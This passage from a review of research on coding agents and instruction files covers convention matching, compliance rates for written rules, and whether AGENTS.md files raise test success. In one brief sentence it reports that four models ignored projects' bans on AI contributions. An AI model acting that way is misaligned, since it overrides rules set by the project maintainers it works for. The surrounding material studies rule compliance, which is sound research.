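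Throughout this second stage, the prompt included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming any. Zhu and colleagues included it because contribution guides often do. The 359 of 360 therefore measures how well agents follow an instruction to match the code, and no condition isolates the effect of that instruction. An agent asked only to add an endpoint might imitate less. The contrast between task files and project files is less affected by this problem, since the instruction was the same in both cases and did not specify which files to match. The results apply fairly directly to projects whose instruction files instruct agents to follow the existing style.

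### Copying a file or inferring a convention

An agent that matches the existing code might be using the most similar file as a template, or it might be comparing several files to work out the project's convention. Both methods produce the same code unless the files follow different conventions, so Zhu and colleagues also moved the examples around while keeping their number fixed.

The next table gives the number of runs out of 15 that used the alternative, depending on which task files contained it.

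| Agent and alternative | Create | Update | List | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, `projectId` style | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8, text IDs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, text IDs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6, text IDs | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |

In the first row, Sonnet seems to have copied the list file. It used `projectId` in most runs when that file did and never otherwise, so one example there had more effect than two elsewhere. Opus seems to have counted files instead. It never used `projectId` when only one file did, but usually used it when two did, wherever they were. It seems to have counted only the task files, because four of the project's six endpoints still used numbers when two task files were changed.

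GPT-6 Sol needed two examples of text IDs, one of them in the list file, so it fits neither description. It used text IDs in none of 15 runs when the create and update files had them, and in all 15 when the update and list files did. Sonnet's behaviour also depended on the choice. For text IDs, the create and update files had little effect separately but a strong effect together, which template copying wouldn't produce. Neither copying nor inference, then, describes agents in general.

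Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the list file matters so much. It's probably because the new endpoint reads a task, and listing is the only one of the three existing task operations that reads without changing anything, which would make it the natural template. If this is right, the update file should become the influential one when the agent is asked for an endpoint that archives a task, which would be easy to test.

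Another result counts against pure copying. When all three task files used the `data` wrapper and the project files did not, Sonnet adopted it in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the project files used it as well, both agents adopted it in all 15. An agent copying from one task file would not have been affected by the project files. Sonnet and Opus may have been unsure about a wrapper they would not normally write, and treated its wider use as a sign that it was intended.

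Several other observations could separate the two explanations:

- **A meaningless quirk in the likely template.** If the list file alone contained an unused import, an agent that copies would tend to carry it over. An agent looking for conventions should leave it out.
- **A related file in an unrelated place.** The task files are both closer in subject to the new endpoint and grouped apart from the project files, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. Moving a task endpoint in among the project code would show which one counts.
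- **A reason in the project's history.** Suppose the newest commit converts the list file to text IDs and its message announces that the other files will follow. This should sway an agent that is trying to work out what the team wants, even if the code it would copy from still uses numbers.

The difference matters most during a migration. Suppose most of the refund project's modules have moved to logging but the charge endpoint still uses print. An agent that takes the charge endpoint as its template would write print statements into the refund endpoint, no matter how many other modules use logging. The pooled figures suggest that finishing the migration in a neighbouring part of the code helps very little, and that converting one of three nearby files helps only some of the time.

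### A written rule against every file

In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues picked a target, either text IDs or the `data` wrapper, and made all six endpoints use the opposite. They ran the test with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. A run succeeded if the endpoint passed the hidden tests and used the target.

None of 60 runs succeeded without guidance. With a written rule in the prompt, 59 succeeded; with only a short code example of the target, 38 did; and with both, all 60 did.

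The agents differed in how often they followed an example snippet in the request. GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 30 of its runs. Sonnet followed it in 8 of 15 runs for the wrapper and in none of 15 for text IDs. Yet when a single existing file, the list endpoint, used text IDs, Sonnet had adopted them in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-6 Sol almost never had. GPT-6 Sol seems to have treated the snippet as an instruction, while Sonnet seems to have given it less weight than a line in the file it was imitating. A developer who pastes in a snippet as a pattern to copy can rely on GPT-6 Sol to follow it, but not on Sonnet.

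The 59 successes may also depend on the rule's wording, which specified what to do in the new endpoint and gave that precedence over the way existing endpoints did it. Few lines in real instruction files include such a statement. A bare "Use text IDs" might work as well, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one. In a separate set of runs, they tested where the rule appears, and the agent followed it all 60 times when it was in the prompt and all 60 times when it was in the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Following a rule this consistently is useful when the rule is current but harmful when it is out of date, as Xu and Wu's experiment shows.

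### The same test on open-source code

A service with six short files is much simpler than most software, so Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on four open-source web services, two in Python, one in Go and one in TypeScript. They rewrote the existing code for the resource that the agent would extend. If a project had a similar resource, they rewrote its code too, so that the two agreed in some runs and conflicted in others.

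The agents' error handling matched the nearby pattern in all 945 runs that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify. Changing the similar resource made no difference. This strongly supports the main result, but only for one kind of choice.

The result for the `data` wrapper was weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that 355 of 417 working endpoints, or 85%, followed the nearby code. But 207 of the 417 came from projects where the nearby code had no wrapper, and agents omit the wrapper by default. Where the nearby code did use a wrapper, 148 of 210 endpoints, or 70%, followed it. GPT-6 Sol used the wrapper in at least 11 of 15 runs in every condition. Sonnet used it in every run in two of the projects but in none of 30 runs in the Go project, where every nearby endpoint had one. Evidently an agent can keep its default in some codebases even when every nearby example differs, and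 the study does not explain why Sonnet did so in the Go project.

A rule in the instruction file largely removed these differences. When the nearby code used unwrapped responses throughout, none of the 120 runs without a rule added the wrapper, while 117 of the 120 runs with a rule added it and passed the tests. The three failures were all Sonnet runs in the same Python project, and one of them added the wrapper but broke something else.

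### What happens in real pull requests

If agents match existing code this well, reviewers should rarely have to correct them on a project's conventions. But studies of real pull requests are often cited as showing the opposite. Voria and colleagues, for example, write that agents' pull requests need substantial human revision because the agents don't follow project-specific conventions.

The study they cite supports a weaker claim. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, 45.1% of those made with Claude Code and 41.5% of the others changed between submission and merging, a difference that was not statistically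 significant.

Only some of the revisions also concerned conventions. Watanabe and colleagues read the 214 revised Claude Code pull requests and found bug fixes in 47.7%, documentation changes in 29.0%, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in 27.1% and style changes in 23.4%. The style changes appeared in 50 pull requests, about one in ten of all those merged. Some of them removed unused imports or corrected the order of imports, which an automatic checker can catch in almost any project. Some of the refactoring concerned how the project was organised, as when a reviewer moved duplicated start-up code into one shared service. But Watanabe and colleagues did not sort the revisions to pull requests written by people, so the study can't establish that agents break conventions more often than people do. Claude also co-authored revisions in 41.1% of the revised pull requests,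 so the corrections weren't all human work. The models that Watanabe and colleagues studied are also more than a year older than the newest ones that Zhu and colleagues tested.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports even less correction. Of 364 merged pull requests from several agents, 79.1% had no visible exchange of feedback and no commits from a reviewer. This doesn't prove that the agents followed the project's conventions, since a developer may have corrected the code before opening the pull request, or a reviewer may have let small departures pass. The measure of correction is also narrower than that of Watanabe and colleagues, who counted any commit after the first.

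Project size could explain some of the gap between experiments and practice. An agent can read everything in a project with six endpoints, but in a large project it may never open the file that shows how the team does something. If agents see less of a large project than people do, reviewers should have to point them to existing code outside the change more often as projects grow, and this increase should be steeper than for human authors. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) tested this prediction and found only weak support, which depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Reviewers also pointed human authors to such code more often in larger projects. More than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that developers had opened under their own accounts, and those developers may have supplied what the agents missed.

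The best field evidence that agents bring their own habits into projects concerns mocks. A mock replaces a real part of the system, such as a database or payment provider, during a test. Mocks make tests quick and repeatable, but a test that relies on them can pass even when the real parts don't work together. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits.

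That comparison mixes projects with different mocking habits, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other contributors inside the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical rates were 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which they class as a small effect. In the 282 repositories with between 10 and 49 agent commits, the rates were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. The gap could mean that agents don't simply reproduce each project's habits, but agents may also receive different work. Tests for code that calls outside services, for example, will contain more mocks whatever the agent prefers. Some commits in the comparison group may also contain unlabelled agent-written code.

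An agent that adds a mock may be following the project's conventions. Home Assistant, a home automation system, tells agents in its Copilot instruction file to mock external services, and its main repository is among those with the most agent commits that add mocks. Most projects give no such guidance. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 CLAUDE.md files on GitHub, of which 102,000 mentioned tests and only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

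The browser-use project, a tool that lets language models operate a web browser, does give guidance on mocking. Its CLAUDE.md includes the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks. Three involved language models, which the exception allows, and the other two appear to break the rule.

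## How reliably agents follow written rules

Hora and Robbes found only five relevant commits under browser-use's rule against mocks, too few to estimate how often agents obey it. A larger sample would not settle how to measure compliance, which is the share of applicable cases where the agent's work satisfies a standing rule. A case can be one function, one commit or a whole session, and the same work can score very differently depending on which is used.

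In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested how reliably Claude Code follows a single rule that a program can check. The rule told it to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal code-audit system. The comment has no effect on the software. Agents without an instruction file never wrote it in 1,669 functions, so practically every appearance of it elsewhere is due to the rule.

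In the main part of the experiment, Sonnet 4.6 did five tasks on a small website template, with 230 sessions for each task.

| Task | Functions per session | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Add an endpoint that reports whether the service is working | 1.0 | 82.6% |
| Build a reusable button | 1.2 | 84.4% |
| Add a login system | 16.0 | 72.7% |
| Restructure the sidebar | 17.5 | 45.1% |
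| Build an analytics page | 15.0 | 71.3% |

Compliance was about 63% across all 11,637 functions, and 71% if each task counts equally. It was 34% if a session counts as compliant only when every function has the comment, because 756 of the 1,150 sessions had at least one omission.

The agent did worse on larger tasks than the 34% figure suggests. In the two small tasks, it left the comment out of 82 functions, so at most 82 of those sessions had an omission. At least 674 of the sessions with an omission were therefore among the 690 on the three larger tasks, which means that at most 16 of those 690, about 2%, followed the rule throughout.

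The right unit for measuring compliance depends on what the rule is for. If the audit system needs only a rough idea of how much code agents write, compliance in 63% of functions may be enough. For a rule against committing passwords, even one breach is harmful, so the session is the better unit.

These figures are much lower than those of Zhu and colleagues, whose agents followed a rule in the instruction file in all 60 runs of one test. Part of the difference is that each of their runs produced only one endpoint, which gave the agent few chances to break the rule. But Sonnet 4.6 also missed about one function in six on McMillan's small tasks, so task size can't be the whole explanation. The kind of rule may matter too. Zhu and colleagues' rule specified how to do something the task required anyway, such as returning an ID, whereas the tracking comment is a step the task doesn't require.

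### Length, position and contradictions

McMillan mainly wanted to find out whether the layout of an instruction file affects compliance. The experiment varied the file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. Each version had 50 sessions, ten per task, except in the contradiction test. That test used 100 sessions per version, half with the rule in the middle of CLAUDE.md and half with it at the end. The percentages below are percentages of functions.

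| What varied | Versions | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with an AGENTS.md; with an AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting line in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

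None of these differences was statistically detectable. McMillan's data favoured no effect over an effect by roughly ten to one for length and nineteen to one for contradiction. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker and rules out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

McMillan's result on length is evidence that surrounding text doesn't make an agent less likely to follow a rule, at least in files of up to 500 lines. This seems to contradict Anthropic's advice to keep files under 200 lines, but McMillan measured only one rule, and a long file in a real project usually contains more rules to follow at once. An agent could follow that one rule just as often while breaking more of the others.

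The result on contradictions is also limited because the conflict was indirect. The second file contained an instruction to keep function bodies clean and free of comments, but it did not mention `// @tracked`. An agent could reasonably treat the tracking comment as a specific exception to a general preference for tidiness. A file with the rule "Do not add `// @tracked`" would be a harder test, and McMillan accepts that a more obvious conflict might have an effect.

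### What happens as a session goes on

The largest effect McMillan found was one the study hadn't set out to test. With each further function that the agent wrote in a session, the odds that it followed the rule fell by about 5.6% on average. Odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. If the decline were constant, ten more functions would give:

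9 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 5.06, and 5.06 / (1 + 5.06) ≈ 83.5%

An agent that started at 90% compliance would be at about 83.5% ten functions later. This average decline is modest, but the results varied widely between tasks. The login task showed no overall downward trend. In the sidebar task, the odds of compliance fell by 4.5% per function, which would lower 90% to about 85% after ten functions. In the analytics task, they fell by 16.9% per function, which would lower it to about 59%.

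The decline was also uneven within each task. McMillan grouped functions by file type and by the order in which the agent wrote them. In the analytics task, compliance in component files (the reusable pieces of a page) fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 66% among the 4th to 15th and 14% among the 16th to 23rd. Compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. In the login task, compliance in component files fell from 90% to 55%, then rose to 84%.

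The agent may be less likely to add the comment to certain kinds of function, which come late in some tasks. McMillan found that the mix of functions did change over a session, but leaves the cause of the omissions open. If the agent were simply forgetting the rule over time, the late page and layout files should have been affected too.

Agents also often returned to the rule after breaking it. In sessions with an omission, the first one typically came at the fourth function, and the agents still added the comment to 55% of the functions after that. In the 112 sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, 28% of the functions still lacked the comment.

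Compliance also declined on average with Opus 4.6, and with Sonnet 4.6 on Umami, a larger analytics program, but the starting levels differed. With the same instruction file and version of Claude Code, Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%, although Opus was the more capable model. On Umami, Sonnet complied in 56.7%. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning mode, so the improvement may not be due to the model. Each session consisted of a single request, whereas in ordinary use a developer may correct the agent halfway through or repeat the rule.

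The sidebar task, which had the lowest compliance, was the only one that consisted mainly of changing existing code. Sharma also reports that agents struggled to follow his rules on projects they hadn't built from scratch. Both observations fit the idea that existing code makes agents less likely to follow written rules, but one task and one developer's experience are weak evidence, and the sidebar and analytics tasks differed in many other ways.

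### One rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the rule, which McMillan had kept fixed. They took 86 programming tasks from ten open-source projects that already had an instruction file, and added one rule as the file's last line. The rule again asked for a tracking comment, this time `# @tracked` below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed.

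The four versions follow four of the styles that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found in real files:

- The **prescriptive** version simply gives the order.
- The **explanatory** version gives the same order and adds that a code-audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched.
- The **conditional** version begins "If you add or modify a Python function" and then gives the order.
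- The **prohibitive** version begins "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

Each of the four agents attempted every task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. Tsuchida and colleagues excluded sessions in which the agent changed no Python function.

| Harness and model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
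|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a large difference for Sonnet 5, which followed the prescriptive version about four times as often as the prohibitive one. It mattered much less for Opus 5, whose only statistically significant differences were between the conditional version and the two more direct ones. The two open-weight models rarely followed the rule in any form. Tsuchida and colleagues ran them only in the qwen-code harness, so the cause could be the models, the harness or the way the two work together.

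The conditional version did worse than both the prescriptive and the explanatory ones wherever wording had a significant effect. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent must first decide whether the condition applies, which makes the rule easier to overlook. This is plausible but incomplete, because the prescriptive version has the same condition. It covers every function "you add or modify", so all four versions ask for the same thing. The position of the condition in the sentence may matter more than its presence.

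Giving a reason for the rule helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Opus 5. A reason might be more useful when a rule doesn't quite fit the situation and the agent has to work out what the rule's author would want. This experiment had no such cases, since the rule's wording settled what to do with every function.

The prohibitive results are probably weak evidence about how agents follow ordinary prohibitions. "Never commit directly to the main branch" tells an agent not to do something, whereas the tested sentence uses a double negative, an unusual way to ask for a comment, to make the agent add one. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence per style and acknowledge that the differences may come from those sentences rather than the styles. For a developer using Claude Code, it still seems sensible to write a direct order where one will do, since neither Claude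 model did significantly better with any other style.

Opus 5's 78% is a share of sessions, so the most comparable figures in McMillan's experiment are 34% for all sessions and at most 2% for the larger tasks. The newer model may well be better at following rules. But an agent can avoid omissions much more easily when it changes two functions in a session than when it changes sixteen, so the two studies can't show how much better the newer model is.

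### Real rules in real commits

Both experiments used an artificial comment, whereas Voria and colleagues tried to check rules that developers had written for their own projects against the code that agents produced under them. They combined instruction files collected by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues with a dataset of coding agents' commits, which gave them 621 versions of the files and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories. The files date from 2025, so the results probably describe older models than those in the two experiments.

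Most of what the files contained dropped out before Voria and colleagues could check it.

| What remained at each step | Number | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate instructions that a language model extracted from the files | 14,902 | 100% |
| Those the file states explicitly | 10,324 | 69.3% |
| Those that also ask for a concrete action | 8,726 | 58.6% |
| Those that also leave evidence in the project's files | 6,552 | 44.0% |
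| Those with an accepted checking program | 4,123 | 27.7% |
| Those with at least one commit to check | 2,053 | 13.8% |

The requirement for evidence cut the number of rules about building and running software from 767 to 189. If a file says "run the linter" (a program that looks for style problems and likely mistakes), the finished code usually doesn't show whether the agent did. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents run the commands in these files, even though commands are among the most common things developers include. Researchers have to watch the agent work to find out, as in an experiment that Voria and colleagues cite, where agents used tools far more often when the file named them.

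For each remaining rule, a language model wrote ten checking programs and ten pairs of made-up commits, with one commit in each pair following the rule and the other breaking it. Voria and colleagues accepted a program if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another program agreed with it on most of them. They then ran the accepted programs on real commits that touched the relevant kind of file, so a rule about naming Python functions, for example, wasn't checked on a commit that only changed a settings file.

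Average compliance was 59.8%, but few rules were close to that average. Agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 rules (54.4%) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3%) in none, and the other 171 (8.3%) in some.

Part of this split arises because few commits were available to check each rule. The median rule had only three, and 540 rules had just one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among the 819 rules with at least five commits, Voria and colleagues still found that 86.2% were always or never followed. If agents had followed every rule at random 60% of the time, that share would have been about 9% at most.

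Errors in the checking programs may account for more of it. One of the researchers checked 94 accepted programs and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their rule. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. Suppose a file says to name each test after the module it covers, "such as `test_refunds.py`". A faulty program might look for a file with exactly that name in every commit, and would report that agents never follow the rule. Checking more commits wouldn't correct this, because the program would make the same mistake each time.

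Other programs were too lenient, and about 62% of the accepted ones reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to the rule. Voria and colleagues tried to screen out such commits, but a commit touching any Python file could still count for a rule about one kind of Python file. They argue that true non-compliance is therefore at least as high as they measured. Their own check of the programs undermines this claim, because the overly strict programs inflate the figure and nobody knows which error is larger.

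Scoring whole commits or sessions can also make partial compliance look like none. If a checking program fails a commit for one badly named function, an agent that names 70% of functions correctly will fail most commits with several functions. In McMillan's three larger tasks, the agent added the comment to 45% to 73% of functions, but almost every session would have failed a test that required the comment on every function. The typical commit in Voria and colleagues' data changed only one file, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

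The study also has no comparison with agents that never saw the rules, so agents that followed a rule might have done the same without it. For example, Zhu and colleagues' agents chose the field name `completed` by default, so a rule requiring that name would have scored 100% without changing the agents' behavior.

Agents seem to break some rules every time. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a test in which none of four models obeyed projects' bans on AI contributions. So Voria and colleagues are probably right that agents treat some rules very differently from others, but the exact shares of 54.4% and 37.3% depend heavily on imperfect checks.

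### Which rules and which agents

Compliance also varied with what the rule was about. The table leaves out categories with fewer than 40 tested rules.

| Category | Rules tested | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running | 62 | 69.9% |
| Building | 48 | 67.5% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% |
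| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

(Voria and colleagues kept two overlapping categories for building software so that others could compare their results with earlier work.)

Only the difference between rules about implementation details and rules about testing held up when the minimum number of commits per rule was raised. Rules about the development process, such as how to write a commit message, had the lowest average in the table. But only 14 of those 50 rules had three or more commits, so their low score is worth investigating but isn't a firm result. Only 18 security rules were tested, and they averaged 58.6%.

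Copilot averaged 66.0%, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%. Copilot's lead over Claude Code persisted under stricter requirements, but its lead over Codex, which had only 117 tested rules, did not. Each agent worked in different projects under different rules, so these averages don't rank the three fairly. A team whose Copilot file mostly covers code style would get a higher score than one whose CLAUDE.md mostly covers testing, even if both agents followed rules equally well.

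### Keeping ten rules at once

A developer usually wants the agent to follow all the rules that apply to a task. OctoBench, a benchmark that Ding, Liu and colleagues presented in 2026, tests how well agents follow instructions while working on software projects. Tsuchida and colleagues report that compliance with individual rules on OctoBench ranged from 79.75% to 85.64%. At those rates, an agent given several rules could easily break at least one.

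Suppose that ten rules apply to a task and that the agent's success with one has no bearing on its success with the others. The chance of keeping all ten is then the chance of keeping one, multiplied by itself ten times:

- At 79.75% per rule: 0.7975¹⁰ ≈ 10.4%
- At 85.64% per rule: 0.8564¹⁰ ≈ 21.2%

An agent that follows each rule about four times in five would therefore follow all of them about one time in ten. The difference between the lower and higher rates looks small for a single rule, but it doubles the chance that the agent follows every rule.

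The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the agent breaks all of its rules in the same few tasks, it could keep all ten nearly 80% of the time even at the lower rate. If it instead breaks two rules in every task, it will never keep all ten. The rate per rule can be the same in both cases, so a benchmark also has to count the tasks in which the agent kept every rule.

McMillan's data allow a check of this kind, although for one rule across many functions rather than for many rules. Multiplying the compliance rates for the three larger tasks predicts that about three of 690 sessions would have no omissions. The actual number was at most 16, so the prediction may be several times too low, but it is right that almost every session would have an omission.

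Agents may not be equally likely to follow every rule. If the split that Voria and colleagues report is even roughly right, an agent's failures would mostly come from the same rules each time. For example, if agents always followed 80% of the rules in a pool and never followed the other 20%, and each project had ten rules drawn at random from that pool, about 11% of projects would have only rules that agents follow. Agents would produce fully compliant work every time in those projects and never in the rest.

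The average across all of these projects is still about 11%, the same as if every rule had an independent 80% chance of being followed. If failures were independent, running the agent ten times on the same task would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one fully compliant result. But if the agent never followed one of the rules, every attempt would fail, and the developer would have to reword the rule or enforce it some other way.

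Real rules probably fall between these extremes, since McMillan's agents followed a rule in one function and broke it in the next. In either case, as Voria and colleagues conclude, checking that an agent follows a few of a project's rules gives little assurance that it follows the rest.

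## Whether instruction files improve the work

An agent can follow an instruction file perfectly and pass no more tests than it would without the file. Suppose the refund project's file is up to date and tells the agent to use logging instead of print. Following that instruction doesn't change the test results, because the tests only check refunds, but the developer still prefers the version with logging. There are therefore three things to measure: whether the agent follows the file, whether the file helps it pass tests, and whether the developer prefers the result.

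*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 GitHub repositories, says it is contested whether instruction files help agents. But the two papers it cites on this point focused on different outcomes, one on how many tasks agents complete and the other on how fast they work.

### Tests passed with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether agents completed their tasks. SWE-bench, the usual benchmark for fixing real bugs, has no developer-written instruction files in its tasks, so they built a new benchmark called CTXBENCH. They searched GitHub for Python projects with an instruction file, a test suite and at least 400 pull requests, and turned 138 pull requests from 12 of these projects into tasks. For each task, the agent received a description of what to do and the project as it stood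 before the change. It succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

Each of four agents attempted every task once with no instruction file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file its model had generated using the harness's recommended command, such as `/init` in Claude Code.

| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
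| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect at all, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in five (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered the average by about 2 points on CTXBENCH and by 0.5 points on 300 SWE-bench tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. (Press accounts of the paper's February 2026 version give different figures.)

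The 2.4-point gain is a net 13 extra successes in 552 attempts. Most of it came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model, which had 11 more successes. GPT-5.2 gained four and GPT-5.1 mini two, while Sonnet 4.5 lost four.

Files written by developers did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038). The 7% gap that Gloaguen and colleagues report is relative, and equals about 4 percentage points. This was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is modest, but it is stronger than the evidence that developers' files are better than no file.

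Both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH. The developers' files raised it by about 19%, and GPT-5.2 had the largest increase, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

### What the agents did with the files

The instruction files changed which commands agents ran. Gloaguen and colleagues recorded every command and found that agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and under 0.05. Part of this gap could arise because projects whose files name uv are also set up for it. But on the same tasks, agents also used uv and the project's own tools more with a file than without one. Voria and colleagues mostly couldn't check the commands agents ran because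 they worked from finished commits.

Agents given an instruction file also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing sections from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBENCH fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in its success rate.

Overviews of the codebase didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had one, as did nearly all the generated files except those by GPT-5.1 mini. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how many steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the original pull request had changed. Neither kind of instruction file meaningfully reduced this number, and for GPT-5.1 mini it rose. That model often ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly, although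 the harness had already put the text in its context.

One likely reason is that the agents could learn the same things from the project's other documentation. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by generating the instruction file and then deleting each project's documentation (all Markdown files, example code and the `docs` folder). Without it, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average across the three agents and tended to do better than the developers' files. A generated overview can help, but mainly in a project with little other documentation.

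### A benchmark with few unstated preferences

CTXBENCH is a weak test of whether instruction files convey what a developer wants, because its task descriptions left little unstated. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, and some pull requests had no description. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore had an agent, Codex with GPT-5.2, write each task description in a standard form, with steps to reproduce a bug and the expected behaviour. For a new feature, the agent also had to specify the inputs, outputs and error handling, including the exact wording of any message the user would see. The agent could see the original solution but was told not to reveal it.

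The researchers also wanted tests that any correct solution would pass. An agent wrote the new tests, and the researchers loosened them by hand for 25 of the 138 tasks. For example, one test had required a particular error message when a user tried to run a library as a program. The revised version only checks that the attempt fails.

Both decisions make sense in a test of programming ability, since an agent shouldn't fail for guessing the wrong error message. But they remove much of the specification gap, the difference between what was written down and what the developer wants. In ordinary use, a developer might ask for "a refund endpoint" and leave the instruction file to specify how to format amounts and handle errors. In CTXBENCH, the task description would already state whatever the tests depended on, and the tests would accept any choice about the rest, so a line about conventions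 in the instruction file could hardly affect the score.

Gloaguen and colleagues also used their procedure to rewrite SWE-bench task descriptions, which gives an idea of how much the information missing from the originals mattered. Without any instruction file, the rewritten descriptions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. These gains of 14 and 17 points are far larger than the 2.4 points from developers' files. The comparison favors the rewritten descriptions, because people writing instruction files can't see the solution to every future task. Still, better information about what to build clearly helped these agents, and every agent in CTXBENCH had that information with or without an instruction file.

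Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting developer-written files to what the README doesn't cover, such as specific conventions. That seems sensible, but their benchmark mostly can't score conventions, so the recommendation is based on the drawbacks of other content and not on any measured benefit from the content they recommend.

### Why agents failed

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, run in July 2026 with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The tasks came from three Python projects. Agents worked with no guidance, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could open as needed. Codex did 17 tasks and Claude Code did 15 of those, three times each in every condition, for a total of 288 scored runs.

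| Agent | No guidance | Full AGENTS.md | Wiki pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

Khatri found that instruction files had no measurable effect on correctness. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since on most tasks the agents either passed every time or failed every time. According to Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would miss even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks.

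Khatri's analysis of four tasks that agents had nearly solved is more informative. In one, on the opshin compiler, the agent built a whole optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another opshin task, it knew the relevant rule from the code but connected the check wrongly. In a third, on Google's Firebase library, the developers wanted the software to renew its login token ahead of time, but the agent's version waited for a request to fail and then retried. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project.

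This fits the compiler bugs well, but not the Firebase case. Whether to renew a token early or retry later is a design choice, and one line in an instruction file could settle it. Khatri ran the Firebase task and one of the opshin tasks again, 36 times in all, and the projects' real files didn't help. Codex failed every time. Claude Code passed the Firebase task in two of three runs without guidance, one of three with the AGENTS.md and none with the wiki. Khatri tested the files as they stood, and leaves open whether a line written for the task would have helped.

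### Time saved and missing facts

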